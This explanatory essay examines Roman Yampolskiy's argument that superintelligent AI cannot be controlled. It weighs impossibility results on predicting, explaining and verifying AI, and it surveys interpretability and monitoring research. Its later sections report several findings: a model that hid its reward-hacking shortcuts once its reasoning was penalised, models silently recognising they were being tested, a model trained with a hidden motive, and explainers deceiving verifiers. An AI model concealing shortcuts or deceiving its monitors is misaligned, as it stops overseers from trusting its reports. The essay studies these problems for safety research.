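# The argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled, built from impossibility results

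## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

The AI control problem is the question of how people can stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves. Most AI safety researchers think this problem can be solved, though perhaps with difficulty. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues instead that no design could let humans benefit from a superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task) while staying safely in control of it. This claim, the uncontrollability thesis, rests on impossibility results, which are proofs and arguments that people cannot fully predict, understand, check or instruct a system more intelligent than they are. Based on this thesis, Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI destroys humanity above 99 percent.

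### What Yampolskiy claims

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) condenses dozens of published definitions of the control problem into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This is hard because it requires control, safety and benefit together. Not building such a machine would keep humanity safe from it but forgo the benefit, while a benevolent machine that runs everything might provide safety and benefit without human control.

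*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates a narrow control problem from a wide one. The narrow problem, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wide problem, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and is often called value alignment, is how to make sure that the system turns out well by human standards. Control in Yampolskiy's sense requires solving both, so his thesis could be true even if Russell's problem has a solution.

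Yampolskiy's own answer varies in strength. His strongest claim is that no possible design for superintelligence is safe. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, he claims only that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled", and in the introduction, he writes that people can hope at best for "Safer AI", never for AI that is 100 percent safe. Sometimes he argues only from the absence of a proof. The publisher's press release for his 2024 book, which appeared as Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?*, concludes that nobody should develop AI without a proof that people can control it.

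These versions are far apart. Hardly any engineer would dispute that no complex machine is perfectly safe, and people board aeroplanes anyway. The mild version is alarming because of a premise about the stakes. Where extinction is possible, Yampolskiy writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety", so a system that is merely safer is not safe enough. But he ends the same paper by urging safety researchers to carry on, because they can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that is "a lot better than doing nothing". This advice makes sense only if safety does come in degrees, so that a smaller chance of extinction is worth having.

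### How the argument came together

Yampolskiy built his case one limit at a time, starting with limits on checking proofs and programs. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016, published in Physica Scripta in 2017) points out that every proof needs a checker, that the checker may contain errors, and that whoever checks the checker faces the same problem. More checking can keep raising our confidence in a proof but can never make us certain of it. He also proposed that capability and control are related like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where the more precisely one is known, the less precisely the other can be. He offered this as an analogy, without a derivation from equations like the one physicists have for position and momentum.

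Two more papers came out within a month of each other in 2019. *Unpredictability of AI* argues that no one can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* adds that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and that some fully accurate explanations could not be completely understood by any human. The controllability paper of 2020 combined these limits with results from other fields, such as control theory (the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems). Its journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2022.

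In between, Yampolskiy wrote a survey with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results, sorts them by the mechanism behind each, and notes which have a proof. The book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) then gave each limit its own chapter, alongside chapters on accidents, personhood and consciousness.

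Yampolskiy allows exceptions to his thesis. He considers a program that plays tic-tac-toe explainable, verifiable and fully controllable. His thesis concerns advanced AI, at the other end of the range from such programs.

### Two senses of "impossible"

People use the word "impossible" in two senses, a distinction Yampolskiy takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the word can mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". He admitted that he had always used it in the second sense, which leaves open the possibility that a way exists and the speaker has missed it. In another text from the same year, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Yudkowsky warned that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design,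 so a single counterexample would refute it.

Yampolskiy states that he aims to show impossibility in the first, mathematical sense, but his papers contain claims of both kinds. When he writes that nobody has a control mechanism that would scale to superintelligence, or even an idea for a prototype, he is reporting that nobody sees a way. That may be good evidence that control is difficult, but it does not prove that control is impossible.

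An impossibility theorem shows that nobody can solve a certain problem as the theorem describes it, but changing the description can make the problem solvable. In 1837, for example, Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. The task becomes possible if the straightedge has two marks on it, as Greek geometers already knew. This doesn't contradict Wantzel's theorem, which covers only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, whom Yampolskiy quotes near the end of the 2020 paper, advises that if no method of kind X solves a problem, people should look hard at methods outside X. He complains that impossibility proofs are often careless about whether X covers everything one could try.

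The conclusion of a recent theorem about AI depends heavily on its assumptions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) models a safety checker as a fixed formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. If the system proves only true statements, and the behaviour that a policy permits is varied enough to include cases of any complexity, then there is some permitted behaviour that the checker can never certify. Because the checker proves only true statements, it also never certifies a violation, so the theorem implies only that some harmless behaviour goes uncertified.

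Brcic and Yampolskiy record conditions of this kind for many of the results in their survey, including Yampolskiy's own. They mark the proof that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions", because it relies on a self-contradictory order ("Disobey!"). They list unexplainability as unproved.

### The worst case and the typical case

Many impossibility theorems concern the worst case. However early a traveller leaves for the airport, traffic could be bad enough to make her late, so no departure time guarantees that she catches every flight. Leaving three hours early may still get her there on time 999 times in 1,000. That is a statement about the typical case, and it can't be worked out from the worst-case statement.

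Yampolskiy's 2020 paper deliberately addresses the hardest version of the control problem, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and leaves average and easy cases for future work. He reasons, as is common in cryptography and the theory of computation, that whoever can handle the hardest case can handle the rest. That reasoning applies to solutions but not to impossibility results, because methods that all fail on the hardest case may still do well on easier ones. Even for a self-improving superintelligence, a proof that control can fail would not show how often it does.

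Yampolskiy answers that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, and that they will get only one chance at it. He may be right, but this is a prediction about where AI development will go, and it doesn't follow from any theorem.

### Four kinds of control

Proving that control is impossible requires a definition of control. Brcic and Yampolskiy define it as the ability of one system to influence another to bring about the outcomes the first one wants. They add that control is not enough for safety, since people often want unsafe things. Yampolskiy distinguishes four ways this influence can work, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

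- Under explicit control the car obeys literally. It stops at once, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control it obeys with common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control it acts on the intention it infers. The passenger is probably looking for a restroom, so the car pulls over at the first rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no order. It stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good.

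Yampolskiy himself says that with delegated control the AI is in charge. He builds a dilemma on the four kinds of control, which he states most plainly in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version for general readers in Daily Philosophy. People make mistakes, so a machine that obeys them will sometimes do unsafe things. A machine that overrules them may keep them safe, but then it makes the decisions. Implicit and aligned control lie in between and trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

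The word "guaranteeing" limits the claim. The passenger whose car stops on the shoulder has given up very little control for a good deal of safety, and Yampolskiy allows that a system at some middle point could be very beneficial with only limited risk. The formal result is also narrower than the dilemma, since Brcic and Yampolskiy say the proof covers only explicit control. It would apply equally to explicit control over a human being or oneself. They leave the other three kinds of control to further research.

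Control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, the passenger under implicit control does not choose exactly where to stop but still decides whether the journey continues. On this account, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and this has long been possible.

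### The argument as a chain

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions on AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Their reconstruction of Yampolskiy's argument begins by comparing permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, that proofs about a system that rewrites itself never reach certainty, and that an existential risk allows no second chance. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which is a weaker claim than that AI will cause extinction.

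Koçak and colleagues also compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. They found that the two agree about the current state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable. The two disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people can recover from failures.

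Carried through to extinction, Yampolskiy's argument has four steps:

1. People cannot fully predict, understand, verify or instruct a system more intelligent than they are.
2. So nobody can guarantee control over a superintelligence.
3. Without a guarantee, people will sooner or later lose control of it.
4. Once they have lost control, humanity dies out.

Impossibility theorems apply to the first step and, through it, to the second. The third step requires a claim about how often control fails and over what period, and the fourth requires a claim about what an uncontrolled system would do. Yampolskiy himself qualifies the fourth step, saying that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge.

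## Predicting what a more capable system will do

People who knew what a superintelligence was about to do could step in before it did harm. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, therefore lists predicting an AI's choices among the tools that control would require. In 2019 he offered a proof that nobody can fully predict those choices.

### The proof

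Yampolskiy argues by contradiction, which means that he assumes the opposite of his conclusion and shows that it leads to an absurdity:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself, by doing whatever she predicts it would do.
3. That makes her as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
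5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step is the doubtful one. Someone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer could learn its decisions by running it, but hardly anyone would call her superintelligent for that. The proof works only if she predicts unaided, so it doesn't settle what people can predict with the help of machines. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as less than rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman", which the proof uses but never states.

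The contradiction also arises only if the predictor foresees every decision. Suppose an amateur foresees 95 of every 100 moves that a chess engine would make, copies those, and has to find the other five herself. One blunder can lose a game, so she may still lose to the engine every time. She can therefore predict the engine well and still be much weaker than it, without contradiction.

Yampolskiy includes this limit in his claim with the words "precisely and consistently". "Precisely" means the exact action, not just its general kind, and "consistently" means every time. The proof supports the claim only if it includes both words. He concedes that statistical prediction can do better than chance, though he expects it to do worst with superintelligence in unfamiliar domains. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that the proof allows for predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. They ask how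 much predictability would be enough but don't answer.

### Unknown moves, known result

The idea behind the proof is older than the field of AI safety. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter, which *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would think of. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this to history. He wrote that science-fiction writers "felt an opaque wall across the future", and that existing models would have to be discarded when superhuman intelligence arrived.

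*Vingean uncertainty*, an article from the reference site Arbital, starts from the same idea but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. So in building a superhuman player, they gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they still knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is the state of mind in which people become less sure of a system's actions, but surer of their outcome, as the system becomes more capable.

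How confidently we can predict that a chess engine will win depends on its opponent. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 was uncertain beforehand, because he had beaten an earlier version in 1996. We can safely predict that a modern engine will beat an amateur.

A thought experiment in the article shows that this confidence doesn't come from knowledge of the moves. Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves a probability. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose could give each of them 5 percent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator's predictions for the next move are the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, she suspects that the move is good for a reason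 she missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a commenter objected that there is nothing special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Anyone can predict that many tosses of a fair coin will come out close to half heads without being able to predict any single toss, and a coin isn't intelligent. The comparison with RandomBlue answers this objection. The odds of a single toss are enough to work out the average of a thousand, but the spectator's odds for each chess move are the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, so she can't predict the winner from those odds alone. She also has to know what Deep Blue is trying to do.

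### Knowing the goal

Chess is a favourable case because Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, argue that this advantage disappears with systems that acquire their goals in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers conclude that its goal is to reach the square. Once it is outside the labyrinth and has access to red paint, it paints the ground, because it had learned to prefer red ground. People must already be able to predict what a system will do in new situations to find out which goal it has learned, so they can't rely on knowing the goal to make those predictions.

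This is a serious objection to using chess as a reassuring analogy, but it doesn't make outcomes unknowable, because some predictions are possible without knowing the system's goal. Yampolskiy quotes several. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Nick Bostrom expected economic rationality to make the behavior of competing superintelligent agents partly predictable. Yampolskiy adds his own prediction that all sufficiently intelligent agents, whatever their final aims, will converge on the same instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any aim.

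His case for extinction needs such predictions because it includes a claim about what an uncontrolled system would do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. They think their argument supports a higher probability of catastrophe, but they decline to estimate it because the behaviour of systems more intelligent than people lies behind an "epistemic event horizon". If nothing about that behaviour could be predicted, confident forecasts of either doom or safety would be unjustified.

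### Staying within bounds

Safety may not require a forecast of the final outcome either. It can be enough to know that the system will stay within a permitted set of actions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who plays a strong chess program. She can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows it won't knock the board over, because it can only output moves. A stronger program with the same limit would be no more able to do so.

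Designers can reason in this way about machines more capable than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that an agent building a successor has to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions. The agent can still try to establish that any action the successor takes will meet a given condition.

Choosing the set is difficult. In chess, the legal moves are harmless and the rules define them all. A system that gives advice has a much larger range of outputs, and some harmful ones look like good advice. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He writes that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely find "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The masters could therefore lose control even if they allowed only advice. They could narrow the set further, but Vinge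 thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. How much usefulness the machine would lose depends on the task.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that even this more modest kind of prediction must fail. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If people had a simple procedure that predicted whether a system would stay within bounds, the system could run it on itself and learn part of the result in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist. They defend the assumption as intuitively plausible but do not prove it.

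They also admit that the argument rules out only predictions made with certainty. It therefore doesn't apply to a procedure that gives probabilities. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, and one of the essay's examples is knowing, without much reflection, that one won't have ice cream for dinner. Because the stakes are so high, the two authors insist that such probabilities come with provable margins of error, and they know of no method that supplies these for systems likely to be generally intelligent. They suspect a deeper obstacle in the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that any controller must be as complex as the system it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem more narrowly, noting that it applies to the best possible controller and that a controller can be good enough without being the best.

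### Computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy supports his proof with an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Some processes have shortcuts. An astronomer can use a formula to calculate where a planet will be in fifty years, without working through every day in between. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so finding its exact state after a million steps takes about as much computation as the process itself performs. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram derives this idea from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, the computations people or AIs use to predict a system are at most as sophisticated as the system's own, so they can't systematically "jump ahead" of it. The principle is an unproven hypothesis about nature and programs.

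If Wolfram is right, predicting exactly what a system will do is often no quicker than letting it run. This irreducibility doesn't depend on superior intelligence, since it occurs in some of the simplest programs, such as cellular automata, in which a row of coloured cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. It would also limit a superintelligence, which would have no general shortcut for predicting the world it was trying to take over.

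People can still predict an irreducible program by running it, which is easy for a chess engine. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter version of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, objects that running a potentially dangerous system to see what it does may itself be dangerous. Engineers can reduce that danger by isolating the system from the world, but it then receives different inputs from those it will meet in use, and may act differently.

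Irreducibility also does not rule out approximate prediction. Yampolskiy cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who took cellular automata that are irreducible in detail and built coarser automata that reproduce their large-scale behaviour. Some of the coarser automata were predictable. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure in a tank without tracking individual molecules. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophy paper, argues that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability, and so cannot play the role some philosophers have given it in theories of how complex phenomena emerge.

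Wolfram himself thinks that irreducible systems contain pockets where shortcuts exist, and that these pockets make science possible. Usually nobody knows in advance where they are. In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* he concludes that AI will always have some unexpected consequence, and that no list of principles will ever constrain it completely. That is plausible, but an unexpected consequence can be trivial. Irreducibility gives no reason to think that the surprises will be catastrophic, or that people can't confine them to matters where they do little harm.

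### Averages and single cases

Researchers can measure how well statistical prediction works for current AI systems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 percent, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The same five scored 100 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them reliably.

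An average cannot show how reliable a model is. Suppose one model always fails the same three questions out of a hundred, and another has a 3 percent chance of failing any question on any try. Both average 97 percent. If a tester asks every question four times, the first model gets all four answers right on 97 percent of the questions, but the second does so on only about 89 percent (0.97⁴). Users can learn which questions not to give the first model, but with the second they know only how many errors to expect, not when they will occur.

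Real models fall in between. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a user who knows this can have a person check the answers about images. The figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. They also tested single answers, not agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

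These failures aren't evidence for Yampolskiy's proof, which concerns decisions too clever for people to foresee, because the models are failing at tasks that most people can do. But an unforeseen error matters to anyone relying on a system, whether the system is more capable than people or less, and a system that performs well on average can still make one.

How predictable a system must be depends on how much harm one bad decision can do and how many decisions the system makes. A user can put up with three errors in a hundred if she can correct them afterwards. If a single error could be irreversible, even one chance in a million per decision may be too high, and confirming a rate that low takes a very large number of trials. At that rate, the chance of at least one such error is 0.1 percent over a thousand independent decisions and about 63 percent over a million.

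## Explaining a decision accurately and understandably

People who cannot predict a system's decision can still ask for its reasons before letting the decision take effect. Two claims Yampolskiy made in 2019 limit this safeguard. Unexplainability is the claim that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation.

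The two claims overlap, since an explanation that no human can completely understand is not comprehensible to humans. But Yampolskiy extends unexplainability beyond human listeners, arguing that a second AI given a copy of the first one's program would have just as much trouble explaining what the program does.

### What a shorter account leaves out

Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. The network calculates its answer with a large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. An exact explanation of a rejection would include all hundred facts and every weight, but that would be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. The bank could instead name the two facts that counted most. The applicant would understand that, but the other 98 facts also contributed,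 and the network might have decided differently if it had considered only the two.

He generalises this with a result about data compression. An explanation has to be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision, much as a compressed file has to be smaller than the original but lose nothing. No method can shorten every file without losing information. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so at least one N-bit string cannot be shortened. Any given method can shorten fewer than 1 in 500 N-bit strings by ten bits or more.

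The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which look like random noise. A network that has learned regularities from data is not a random string, and Yampolskiy does not show that any of its decisions are incompressible.

An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole network. Suppose the network rejects every applicant without an income, whatever the other 99 facts are. Then "no income" is a short and completely accurate reason for rejecting one of them, even though it doesn't explain how the network treats applicants who have an income. A borderline applicant's result may have no such reason, because it depends on small contributions from many facts. Some decisions therefore do involve a trade-off between accuracy and brevity, but the compression argument doesn't show how many.

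Yampolskiy advises against limiting a system to decisions it can explain, because it would sometimes pass over the best decision, and that could itself be unsafe. This is a drawback, but people might accept somewhat worse decisions in return for being able to check them.

### Explanations as proofs

The argument for incomprehensibility treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program that sacrifices its queen could explain the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. On this view, explanations can be arbitrarily long and complex, and they have all the limits that proofs have. One limit comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical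 statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He adds that this matching need not preserve what the decisions are about.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list both claims as unproved, noting that both treat an explanation as a proof and assume either an honest explainer or access to the full model. They add that the 2019 paper never specifies what an explanation's accuracy is measured against, and defines understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof. But they count a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. He showed that no agent can fully comprehend itself, where comprehending a system means being able to produce correct proofs about it.

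Treating explanations as proofs is a mistake for most purposes. A proof shows that a decision is right, but people often want to know why a system made it, which can be explained even when the decision is wrong. For example, a chess program's blunder can be explained by its having stopped searching one move too early, though there is no proof that the move was correct. Long proofs can also be useful, since a computer can check a proof too long for anyone to read.

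Yampolskiy also argues, without relying on proofs, that some concepts take a certain level of intelligence to grasp. If a concept required an IQ above 250, no person ever tested could grasp it. He compares our position to that of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. Her parents might tell her that a seed from daddy and an egg from mommy join together in mommy's tummy, or that a stork brings babies.

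This is plausible, but his definitions leave out a difference between the two answers. Both fail his test because neither is 100 percent accurate, but the first is a simplified truth that the child can build on later, while the second is false. People supervising a superintelligence might manage with simplified truths if they could tell them from convenient falsehoods.

### Choosing among explanations

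Brcic and Yampolskiy address that problem in their own theorem, which they call the unfairness of explainability. In it, a decision maker chooses what to do, an explainer gives a simpler account of the choice, and a verifier uses that account to accept or veto the decision. The only perfectly correct explanation is the record of the whole computation, which they paraphrase as "I did it, because of how I did it". The verifier can't use that record, because a verifier who could follow it would not need an explainer.

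According to the first part of the theorem, when several explanations fit a decision, a verifier without the full record cannot tell which is true. Suppose the mortgage network rejects an applicant who has a low income and lives in a poor neighbourhood. "Her income is too low" and "she has the wrong postcode" both fit the rejection. A verifier might accept the first reason but veto the second.

The second part concerns a decision maker that profits when the verifier accepts a harmful decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this profit malignant gain, and claim that it grows as the decision maker gets better at predicting the explainer and the verifier. If one system both decides and explains, it can search for the most profitable pair of decision and explanation that the verifier will accept. If a separate system explains, the decision maker can choose only the decision, and has to predict how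 the explainer will explain it. Separating the two roles therefore helps the verifier, but less so the better the decision maker can predict the explainer.

People who build a system to be useful to them give it information about what they want and what they will accept. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a dishonest system could exploit this information to choose how to deceive its verifier. A system that knew nothing about its verifier would have no reason to prefer one deception to another.

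The theorem has only a sketch of a proof and gives no figure for the gain, which would be zero if the verifier vetoed everything. Its first part also depends on how little the verifier can observe. A bank's auditor could run the mortgage network again with the same income and a different postcode. If the network then approved the loan, income alone could not explain the original refusal. Each test rules out some of the explanations that fitted the original decision. The tests work less well on a system that can recognise them, because it may then behave differently.

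### What control requires

A verifier does not need to understand everything about a decision to veto it. An auditor who wants to know whether the mortgage network discriminates by postcode does not need an account of all hundred facts. Similarly, people might keep control of an AI system by detecting a few dangerous features, such as an intention to deceive them, without understanding most of its workings. Neither of Yampolskiy's claims rules this out, because both concern complete accuracy or complete understanding.

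He gives two reasons for wanting more than detection. After a failure, engineers need an accurate explanation to prevent the next one. And if people get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation, they will not notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative. A detector would help with the second problem only if its designers had anticipated the kind of manipulation that occurred. It could also miss a plan whose harmful consequences neither the system nor its supervisors had foreseen.

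Detectors miss some dangerous actions and flag some harmless ones. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 90 percent of the dangerous actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That may be good enough if people can review the alarms and survive the dangerous action the detector missed.

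### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor the models by reading it. In the terms of Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem, such a model is both the decision maker and the explainer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

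The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent over the run, so the penalty did not stop the behaviour. In a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the first run.

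The result fits the second part of the theorem, though the model need not have planned to deceive anyone. Training rewarded reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, and the model produced more of it. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even after the accident, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught many of them.

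Written reasoning may become less informative even without such accidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore have a greater need for methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

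### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Interpretability researchers study that internal activity. A natural place to start is the neuron, one of the simple units that make up a network, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could explain the activity.

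Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. They had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with the same size and training data, they could interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

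Research at Anthropic points to the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about who wrote a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that models spread a single fact across many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

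These findings weaken the view that neural networks are unreadable in principle, but they don't make a whole decision comprehensible, because a decision involves so many neurons. Yampolskiy made a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that engineers could convert any network into a huge tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand.

Researchers have begun to measure how much of a network an explanation can leave out. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer of one language model and switched off the rest. With about 8 percent of the tested neurons still on, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models of different sizes, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share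 of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons.

So a much shorter account can be nearly accurate, which the phrase "100 percent accurate" obscures. But the account gets longer as models grow, and it still contains far more neurons than a person could keep in mind. This supports Yampolskiy's trade-off in practice, but not a fixed limit, since researchers may find larger units that summarise what many neurons do together.

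### From complete explanation to detection

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey reports that it now focuses on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because full understanding has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams made this change for practical reasons, without relying on an impossibility theorem.

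Individual neurons can already help detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally did better at this than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

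Anthropic has also developed a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the pattern from those words alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the description scores. In safety tests where the model might have deleted important files, the descriptions showed signs 16 percent of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this. On a standard set of programming problems the figure was 26 percent, against less than 1 percent in ordinary use.

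In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. Without the new tool, the auditor succeeded in fewer than 3 percent of attempts, even when it had other interpretability tools. The new tool raised the success rate to 12 to 15 percent, but the auditor still missed the motive in most attempts.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One claimed that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Anyone with the original text can catch an error like that, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the training rewards accurate reconstructions and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. More than one description might allow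 a good reconstruction, which is a new form of the verifier's problem in Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem. The team therefore checks important findings with independent methods.

The tool also requires a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every pattern it describes. In May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

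## Why no program can check every other program for safety

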